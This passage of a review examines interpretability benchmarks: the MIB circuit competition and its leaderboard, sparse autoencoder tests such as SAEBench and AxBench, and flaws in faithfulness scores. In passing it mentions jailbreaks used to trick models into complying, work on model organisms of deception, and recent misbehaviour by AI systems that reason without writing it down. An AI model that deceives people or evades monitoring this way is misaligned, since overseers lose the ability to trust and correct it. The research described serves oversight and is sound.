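The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on all three model-task combinations for which it was entered, though its lead on the colour questions with Qwen-2.5 was only 1.19 to 1.16. Edge selection usually matched the best baselines on CMD, but did very poorly on the colour questions with Llama-3.1. Path scoring did well on GPT-2 small but very poorly on Qwen-2.5, which is only about four times as large. Arad and colleagues concluded that "there is no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

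Even these modest comparisons need some caution. According to the captions, every score comes from the private test set, but the baseline scores match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public one, so the entrants and baselines may have been scored on different data. The scores also depend heavily on the settings. When Nikankin and colleagues ran attribution patching with the usual edge selection on Gemma-2's Mary and John sentences, they got a CPR of 5.62, while the strongest baseline in the organisers' table has 3.20. That gap is far larger than any entrant's lead in the table.

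Many cells are empty. The ensembles covered three of the eleven columns in the organisers' CPR table, which averages addition and subtraction, and edge selection covered nine. Nobody submitted circuits for the science questions on Llama-3.1, the hardest task on the largest model, and nobody entered the InterpBench model, the only one with a known answer. Arad and colleagues warn against concluding from the gaps that a method needs too much computation, because a team may have lacked memory or access to processors before the deadline.

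In the causal variable track, the fourth team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered two non-linear versions of distributed alignment search. The more flexible one adds a small neural network during training, and the simpler one applies a fixed non-linear function to the features. Both improved the scores on RAVEL considerably. For a city's language on Llama-3.1, each raised the average from 63% to 72%.

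The gains were much smaller elsewhere. The simpler version scored 53% on Llama-3.1's carry variable, compared with 54% for the original method. The more flexible version raised the score for the right answer's position in the colour questions from 77% to 81%. Overall, the two versions did about equally well, so the additional network helped little. It remains unclear what non-linear featurizers really find.

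### Who has used MIB since

Arora and colleagues reported in September 2026 that their method, Matryoshka Attribution, ranked first on the circuit leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. They don't say how many entries there are, but the leaderboard has gained at least one important entry since the competition.

Their method learns an importance score for every edge or component. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, keeps the highest-scoring parts, sets the rest to their counterfactual activations, and adjusts the scores to increase the right answer's lead. This is very close to what CPR rewards, and nothing discourages overshoot. A CPR of 5.6 means that f averages about 5.6 over all circuit sizes. In the earlier example, a circuit with an f of 5.6 would give Mary a lead of 40.8, compared with 4 in the full model.

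Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this on the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, using whole components and the public test set. The CMD for those circuits averaged about 0.92 over the 12 pairs of model and task. Their own method, which they ran once without tuning, averaged about 0.24. A random ordering of edges scored around 0.7 in the 2025 tables, so by this measure the leading method's circuits matched the model's behaviour less closely than random ones.

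Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that Matryoshka Attribution was still more faithful than theirs when they gave no credit for overshoot and more weight to small circuits. Its lead is therefore partly real, but the leaderboard's figure of 5.6 alone doesn't show which part is.

Other researchers use MIB without competing on it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares a new attribution method with the published baselines on five Llama-3.1 tasks, and reports the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes its Mary-and-John prompts and its colour prompts from MIB, and uses both of MIB's scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added their own measures, such as how much removing a circuit harms performance on other tasks.

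These papers show that MIB has given researchers a common vocabulary and a set of baselines, which is much of what its makers wanted. But researchers who score their own methods on public data have adopted only half of the common task method. They can still choose which tasks to report and how carefully to tune the competing methods.

There appears to have been no second competition. The call for papers for BlackboxNLP's 2026 meeting lists no MIB task, although seven of the eight organisers of the 2025 competition were again on the committee (BlackboxNLP, 2026). BlackboxNLP also announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability. The accompanying Reproducibility Challenge invites researchers to take a published result and try stronger baselines, remove parts of the method, or test it on other models and data, and it welcomes negative results. Like the competition, the challenge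 asks for rigorous comparison, but participants examine existing claims and there is no ranking.

Only four teams entered the 2025 competition, and most had ties to each other or to MIB. Eight of the nine members of the ensemble team were also on the team that entered the non-linear featurizers. The edge selection team included Arad and Belinkov, who helped to organise the competition, and several of its members had helped to build MIB. Only the path scoring team had no such connection. The private test set limits any advantage insiders might have had, but we can learn little from the competition about whether outsiders find MIB worth the effort.

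The low turnout is only weak evidence that researchers reject benchmarks. The competition was open for only eleven weeks, the benchmark was a few months old, and entrants had to run several models and submit the results in a prescribed format. The later papers show that people who never entered still found the tasks and scores useful.

A high rank shows only that a method did well against a handful of others, on the cells that their inventors had time to fill in. The top method may be far from the best available, and the jump from 1.95 to 5.6 shows how quickly a single new entry can change the order. Too few groups have competed on this leaderboard so far to show whether competition speeds up interpretability research or narrows it.

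## What did shared tests change about sparse autoencoders and steering?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer clearer evidence than MIB of how shared tests affect research. In 2024, researchers competed to improve SAEs on the same two measurements, and in early 2025 several groups tested whether SAEs were useful for anything else. The results were poor enough that a leading team cut back its SAE research.

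### The contest over reconstruction and sparsity

Researchers turned to SAEs because they could not make sense of individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and used SAEs to look for better units.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values h, and the decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂. In the basic design, researchers train both parts to minimise

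‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature values, so training pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

To compare designs on this trade-off, researchers trained several SAEs of each design at different levels of sparsity and plotted reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active features per token. A new design counted as better if it had a lower error than other designs at the same L0. Another common measure, loss recovered, shows how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 when researchers set one layer's activations to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstructions. The SAE has then recovered (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 95% of the loss.

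These measurements take little compute and require no labelled data or judgement about what a feature means. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that papers proposing new designs typically used the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy as their main evaluation. These designs include TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature values, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold below which a feature counts as zero. The papers' results on interpretability were often secondary or inconclusive.

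A better curve of reconstruction against sparsity does not show that an SAE's features are useful. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning each one its own feature, but it would explain nothing about the model.

Real SAEs have a milder problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature has to activate both on text about pigs. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, it only has to activate one. This improves sparsity, but anyone who relies on the "mammal" feature will miss text about pigs. Gaps can also appear for no apparent reason. A feature for words that start with S might respond to only 95% of them.

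Some SAE features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that changing the training penalty removed most of these features. Reconstruction became slightly worse at the same sparsity, while interpretability stayed the same or improved a little. Researchers who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected the change.

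### SAEBench's eight scores

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure more of what SAE users care about. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models and scored them on eight metrics, including loss recovered.

In the automated interpretability test, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Sparse probing tests whether a probe can detect a named concept from one or a few SAE features. Another metric measures absorption. The RAVEL task, which MIB also uses, measures how well SAE features separate a city's attributes. There is also a metric for how well researchers can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model by suppressing features.

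The last two metrics were new. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe on biased data, such as data in which profession and gender always coincide, so that it picks up both. They then delete the SAE features most associated with gender and check whether the probe gets better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, each with its own probe. Deleting the features for one profession should make that profession's probe less accurate without affecting the others.

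Researchers who used only the traditional measures would have ranked Matryoshka SAEs too low. These SAEs contain nested sets of features, and the smaller sets must also reconstruct the activation on their own. They did slightly worse than other designs on the traditional measures but came first on five of the eight metrics, and their advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so ranking first doesn't show that an SAE is better than other methods. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

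### AxBench and the simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with methods that don't use them. Its 500 concepts came from a public list of feature descriptions for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs, so every concept already had an SAE feature with a matching label. The comparison used two layers from each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

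In the detection test, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately confusing because they use a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

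score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent response that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept gets 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, while a fluent response that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0. This scoring matters because strong steering tends to damage the rest of the answer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
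| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. Researchers average the activations on texts with the concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and use the difference as the steering vector. This method beat SAEs on both tests, but SAEs did not lose to every simple baseline. The linear probe, which was almost the best at detection, steered worse than SAEs.

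Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAE labels, which were written by a language model and often describe a particular word instead of a broader idea. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve, so a feature that reliably detects a concept may still be poor at steering a model to express it.

A high score on the detection test is also weak evidence of what Gemma represents. Word counts scored 0.914 without any access to Gemma's activations, because the texts that a language model wrote about a concept tend to repeat the same words. The steering test doesn't have this problem, since a method has to change what Gemma writes.

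### Probing on 113 datasets

Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing, a task on which they thought SAEs had a better chance. If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be less easily misled by noise than a probe trained on raw activations, especially when data is scarce or unreliable.

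They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most of the tests simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They compared a practitioner who could use only five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, with one who could also use SAE probes.

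With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the balance between yes and no labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but having them available made no meaningful difference on average. They also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better when they corrupted up to half the training labels, and it often did worse when the new data differed from the training data, for instance in language.

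*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly looked promising until the researchers put real effort into finding a strong baseline, and then the improvement disappeared. The researchers had hoped for the opposite result. They also concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

### Google DeepMind cuts back

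Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests included jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying. The team trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to generalize better to these datasets than an ordinary linear probe, which can rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

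The linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data, with an AUROC of 0.999. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features separated them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than those trained on the original activations, so the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

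This doesn't prove that the SAEs missed a concept the model uses. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many things, defined partly by whoever labelled the data. If so, even a perfect SAE would not represent it with a few features. But they wanted a tool that could detect harmful intent, and the linear probe could do that.

The team decided to reduce its fundamental research on SAEs and speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in them. It said its own results alone would not have been enough, and cited Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Wu and colleagues on steering, and another group's negative result on removing knowledge. It moved towards other topics, such as model organisms of deception. It advised anyone still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on the reconstruction-sparsity trade-off and more on understanding the flaws that limit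 SAEs in practice.

The team did not give up on SAEs altogether. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, another collection of them, later in 2025.

### Finding what nobody looked for

The main defence of SAEs is that they could reveal something nobody expected. These tests barely measure that ability. AxBench, the probing study, DeepMind's experiment and MIB's SAE test all used concepts chosen in advance, so they compared SAEs with supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, on the work that supervised methods do best.

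DeepMind's own experiment partly supports this defence. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones very well. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only commands, so a probe could have separated them by punctuation alone. They removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

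Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. Both discoveries were about datasets, and neither study tested whether researchers could discover something unexpected about a model, which is what safety researchers would most like to do. An auditing game comes closer to testing this, because the investigators don't know what they are looking for.

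### Do the 2025 results still hold?

In *Steering LLMs?*, the strongest reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) suspected that SAEs had done badly because of their automated labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they found the tag that best matched the posts on which the feature was active, and they kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma-2 about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though usually less well than prompting.

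Jørgensen and Hansen's results can't be compared directly with AxBench's because they used different concepts and kept only those for which the SAE had a well-matched feature. Someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with the concept, whether or not the SAE has a matching feature. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that their concepts were easier. Their results still show that AxBench underestimated what a well-chosen SAE feature can do. They also found that the language model that rates responses gave a concept score of 0 to some that clearly included the concept.

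Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared SAEs with random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). When they generated artificial activations from known features, SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. On real models, SAEs with random features did about as well as trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

Another check is to apply interpretability methods to an untrained network, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics identified brain regions that seemed to respond. Such results mean that a good average score is weak evidence that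 SAE features reflect anything the model learned, though they don't mean that every feature is an illusion.

SAEBench also has problems. Chanin, who helped create it, audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). One test used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could build a perfect SAE from those features. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On a real model, with 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. They account for two of the Matryoshka design's five first places, so its lead is less secure than it seemed in 2025.

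The remaining metrics can distinguish very different SAEs but are unreliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, with different random seeds. On many metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Researchers usually improve a design through small changes like these, so a team that ran the benchmark once could easily adopt a change that did nothing. The most reliable metric, a newer probing test that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, could still barely separate the Matryoshka variants.

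The negative verdict on SAEs still stands for detecting concepts that researchers can name. Jørgensen and Hansen have narrowed the gap on steering but not closed it. Whether SAEs are good at discovery remains open, but the random baselines weaken one argument for them, because people had often cited high interpretability scores as a sign that SAEs were finding real concepts.

### The return to neurons

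In 2026 some researchers went back to studying neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. Arora and Wu, two of the lead researchers on AxBench, also led *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which reports that the neurons in a model's MLP components give as sparse a description as SAE features do. If so, an SAE adds an imperfect approximation without making the description any shorter.

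In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, arguing that the field had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence. In an early image model, the neurons of the last layer looked impossible to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, nearly all of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

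Cammarata criticises the habit of designing ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives while ignoring the original network. Cammarata also warns against optimising the 90% figure, which depends on the threshold for a weak activation and on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested a larger Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised subnetworks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest, so a complete explanation of one prediction would get longer as models grow.

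In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1 responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

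*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares individual neurons with trained methods. Steering with neurons worked about as well, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Supervised methods therefore compete with individual neurons, as they did with SAEs.

Cammarata's reasons for returning to neurons come from months of studying particular neurons and circuits, which better tools made easier. None of this shows that benchmarks drove researchers back.

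### What made the correction possible

The strongest evidence that shared tests changed research comes from Google DeepMind, whose team named the studies that influenced it. The team also had a stake in the earlier competition between SAE designs, since Rajamanoharan had led the work on two of them, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Several studies influenced the team, but they were not all independent of it. Neel Nanda, a senior member of the team, is also an author of SAEBench and the probing study. AxBench came from a separate group, mostly at Stanford.

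The team could use the reconstruction-sparsity curve to choose between SAEs, but not to decide whether to use an SAE at all. SAEBench's additional metrics revealed flaws such as absorption, but they too were mainly useful for choosing between SAEs. AxBench, the probing study and the harmful-intent experiment could provide evidence against SAEs as a whole because each also tested methods that don't use them. In all three, the researchers ran the rival methods themselves, so the correction did not depend on other groups competing in a ranking.

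It is harder to say how much effort researchers wasted on the curve. Smith and colleagues thought the field had over-invested, but nobody can know what researchers would have found by working on something else. Competition to improve the curve also produced the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope, which made most of the later tests possible.

Teams can also change course without a bad benchmark result. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into components and explaining them fully. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down.

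## Can a method score well without finding the real mechanism?

Most claims that one circuit-finding method beats another, including MIB's rankings, depend on faithfulness. If a worse circuit can get a higher faithfulness score, researchers who compete for the top score may produce worse explanations. MIB's success rates for featurizers could also mislead, because a flexible featurizer may compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

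### Worse circuits with higher scores

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task to see whether the more faithful one also reproduced the model's answers better. Other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand for four of the 14 tasks, including the Mary and John task and one in which the model must complete a date range with a later year. The other ten tasks came with InterpBench models, whose mechanisms are known.

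Every circuit got two scores. F measures faithfulness on 100 validation prompts by comparing the probabilities that the circuit and the full model assign to the possible answers:

F = −(average KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's)

KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, so the best possible F is zero. Q is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even if that answer is wrong. (On the date task, Q is the share of valid years.) A misranking occurs when circuit A reproduces the model's behaviour better than circuit B but has the lower faithfulness:

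Q(A) > Q(B), but F(A) < F(B)

Geng and colleagues ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each task with different random seeds, then compared each method's circuits in pairs. On the four hand-studied tasks, misrankings made up 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, one of the strongest baselines in MIB, had the highest rate. On the InterpBench models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

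Most of these errors were small. On the hand-studied tasks, the circuit with the higher F had a Q only 0.9 to 2.0 points lower on average. Q covers 100 prompts, so one point is roughly one prompt, and some of the reversals are probably noise. But the top entries on a leaderboard are often just as close together, so their order could easily be wrong.

A reversal doesn't always mean F is at fault. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 90% and 10%. The first circuit's output is almost identical to the model's, but it produces the other name, so F ranks it above the second circuit and Q ranks it below. Many people would agree with F's ranking here. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores can differ in this way, and they repeated the analysis with two other faithfulness formulas, which gave similar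 rates on the hand-studied tasks.

In these comparisons, both F and Q relied on resampling, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with activations from another prompt. Geng and colleagues then recalculated F using averages or zeros as the replacements, leaving the circuits and Q unchanged. With averages, the misranking rate among the integrated-gradients circuits rose from 24.4% to 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With zeros, among misranked pairs from one method, the circuit with the higher F had a Q almost 12 points lower on average.

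These larger figures are harder to interpret because F used zeros while Q still used resampling. Part of the disagreement between the two scores therefore comes from testing the circuit under different conditions. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q with zeros too, other circuits might have scored better.

The InterpBench models give a clearer result because the right answer is known. On one of them, Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuit with versions in which they had exchanged some connections for others. When activations were replaced with zeros, the worse circuit had the higher F in 71.7% of the comparisons, and its Q was 61 points lower on average. The built-in circuit had a Q of 99.9%, so in nearly all of these errors an altered circuit must have scored higher than the true mechanism. One possible reason is that InterpBench's designers trained the networks with swapped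 activations rather than zeros.

### Putting the model's own activations back

Geng and colleagues suspected that replacing the activations outside a circuit also disturbs the circuit. An attention head inside the circuit still reads from components outside it and may behave differently when those components carry activations from another prompt. A circuit could then score well because the disturbance happens to affect it less, not because it does what the model normally does.

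They tested this on 100 pairs of circuits in which the worse circuit had the higher F on both sets of prompts. In each pair, they restored the model's own activations on some of the connections outside the circuits and recalculated F. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that gave the better circuit the higher F, again on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from was enough.

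The figure of 96 is less striking than it sounds because Geng and colleagues picked the pairs, tried up to 50 sets of connections on each, and counted a pair as a success if any set worked. The experiment shows that the replacement activations can determine which circuit scores higher, but not how many misrankings they cause. It also doesn't provide a better way to score circuits, since the restored activations may contain information that the circuit could not have computed.

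Whatever replacement is chosen, Q also cannot show that a circuit uses the same mechanism as the model, because a circuit can give all the same answers and compute them differently. Geng and colleagues therefore claim only that faithfulness can favour circuits that reproduce behaviour less well, not that they can identify the true mechanism in an ordinary model.

### How the choice of replacement changes the task

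Researchers knew before 2026 that faithfulness depends on what they substitute for the removed activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the Mary and John circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions in the sentence but tested it by removing whole components. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead, which fits the description better, the median score rose well above 100%. Replacing the removed parts with resampled values instead of averages lowered the score, and so did removing components at every position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues also averaged Mary's lead over all sentences before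 calculating the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement partly determines what the circuit has to do. Averages over similar sentences keep what those sentences share, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Zeros remove that shared information too, so the circuit must also contain whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Researchers may reasonably want either circuit, but the two scores measure different things.

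MIB avoids part of this problem by giving all entrants the same counterfactual prompts, but the method that finds the best circuits under that procedure might not do so under another.

### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. The Mary and John circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of its scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and that a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

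Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider this kind of variation mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect. If changing the prompt shifts the full model's lead by only 0.01 but the circuit's lead by 1, the circuit scores 10,000%. The score is so high because the full model barely reacted to the change, and the circuit may still be good on sentences where the effect is larger.

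Small denominators don't explain every bad score. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to one particular question, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They scored each answer by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, the full model scored 0.96 on the original prompt and 0.53 on the altered one, a sizeable difference. The circuit failed to reproduce the answer and scored −0.13, so its faithfulness was −1.57.

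On another question the full model scored −0.04 and the circuit 0.10, which gave a faithfulness of 2.15. A score that rewards higher values would favour this circuit, although it leans towards the right option and the model leans slightly away from it. Wu and Barez propose a bounded score instead. If f is the usual faithfulness, their score is

1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

A perfect circuit gets 1, and any circuit with an f below 0 or above 2 gets 0. Overshooting therefore lowers the score as much as undershooting, and a few extreme prompts can no longer dominate the average. The formula applies the idea behind MIB's CMD to single questions. It cannot correct for the disturbance that Geng and colleagues studied, because it uses the same interventions.

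### Different circuits for the same task

A method that has found the mechanism for a task should find roughly the same circuit from a new sample of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set and comparing the resulting circuits. They measured similarity as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was often unstable. Their own method, which weights the gradients differently, was at least as stable and usually more so, with about the same faithfulness. A leaderboard that ranks only by faithfulness would not show this difference in stability.

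Rewording the prompts had a bigger effect. On a subject-verb agreement task, the sentence patterns fell into two groups, and GPT-2 small's circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, since people can phrase the same task in countless ways. MIB's hidden Mary and John sentences can't reveal this problem because they keep the familiar form.

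But circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models from the openly available Pythia family a simple copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. With three runs for each condition and model, they obtained 75 circuits.

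The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. The different connections therefore don't necessarily mean that the model has a special mechanism for each. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the models that used separate components for the two rules.

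This makes low overlap weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, including in the verb experiment. It is also a problem for benchmarks that compare a circuit with a single answer key, because several circuits might deserve a full score.

Makou and colleagues found that studies can also inflate a method's score by keeping all of a component's outgoing connections once the method has selected any one of them. Many studies do this, and it raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. In Miller and colleagues' test of the Mary and John circuit, however, testing single connections raised the score, so no standard correction could make the two kinds of result comparable.

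### Featurizers that find what isn't there

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit on the featurizer, a researcher can match a network perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The organisers of MIB's 2025 competition based their warning about non-linear featurizers on this proof.

The proof relies on several assumptions, two of which explain most of the result. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so every layer contains all the information about the input. A powerful enough featurizer can therefore read the whole input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variable itself. The second is that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that lead the network to give it. After the researcher swaps the variable, the inverse of the featurizer can turn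 the result into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The intervention therefore succeeds every time, whether or not the network ever used the variable.

Such a featurizer might exist in theory but be impossible to train, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used a version of the Mary and John task and an algorithm with a single variable, which records whether the person acting in the second part of the sentence was named first or second. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, before and after training. The non-linear featurizer had a 100% success rate on untrained models of every size. These models have random parameters and can't do the task, so the score can't reflect a mechanism for doing it.

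Linear featurizers gave more believable results. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear featurizer's success rate rose with the model's accuracy. The most complex non-linear featurizer had a nearly perfect success rate from the start of training.

Limiting a leaderboard to linear featurizers would therefore remove the worst cases and might exclude little else. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to store such a variable non-linearly, though researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. But if a large model does store one that way, a linear method could miss it.

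*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear methods can also combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one test, such a combination let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk grows with more flexible maps, but the paper still recommends trying them when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for false pathways.

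The same question came up years earlier with probes, because a complex probe can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the model. Researchers proposed remedies such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never resolved the debate. Their experiments suggest training the same featurizer on an untrained copy of the model as an easy check. If the featurizer does equally well there, its score is not evidence about what the model learned.

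### A flawed measure or an overfitted method?

Sutter and colleagues' featurizers worked on test sentences they had not seen in training, but their success rate was low when the test sentences contained only new names. The featurizers had learned something about particular names that didn't carry over to others.

A method can score well without finding the real mechanism if it overfits, meaning it does well on data like its training data and badly elsewhere. A suitable hidden test set will reveal this. MIB's hidden test set for the Mary and John sentences uses new names, so it should reveal an overfitted featurizer. This wasn't tested in 2025 because Arad and colleagues received no featurizers for that task.

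A flawed measure is a different problem, which has to be solved by changing the score because new data won't help. In the 100 pairs that Geng and colleagues selected for their restoration experiment, the worse circuit had the higher F on both the validation and the held-out prompts. MIB's CPR has a similar flaw because it rewards overshoot on any set of sentences.

Secret test data and submission limits mainly protect against overfitting, so interpretability researchers have to test their measures as well as their methods.

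### Models with built-in answers

Researchers can test a measure on models whose mechanism is known, such as Tracr's compiled programs and InterpBench's trained networks. Even for these models, they can disagree about which connections belong in the circuit.

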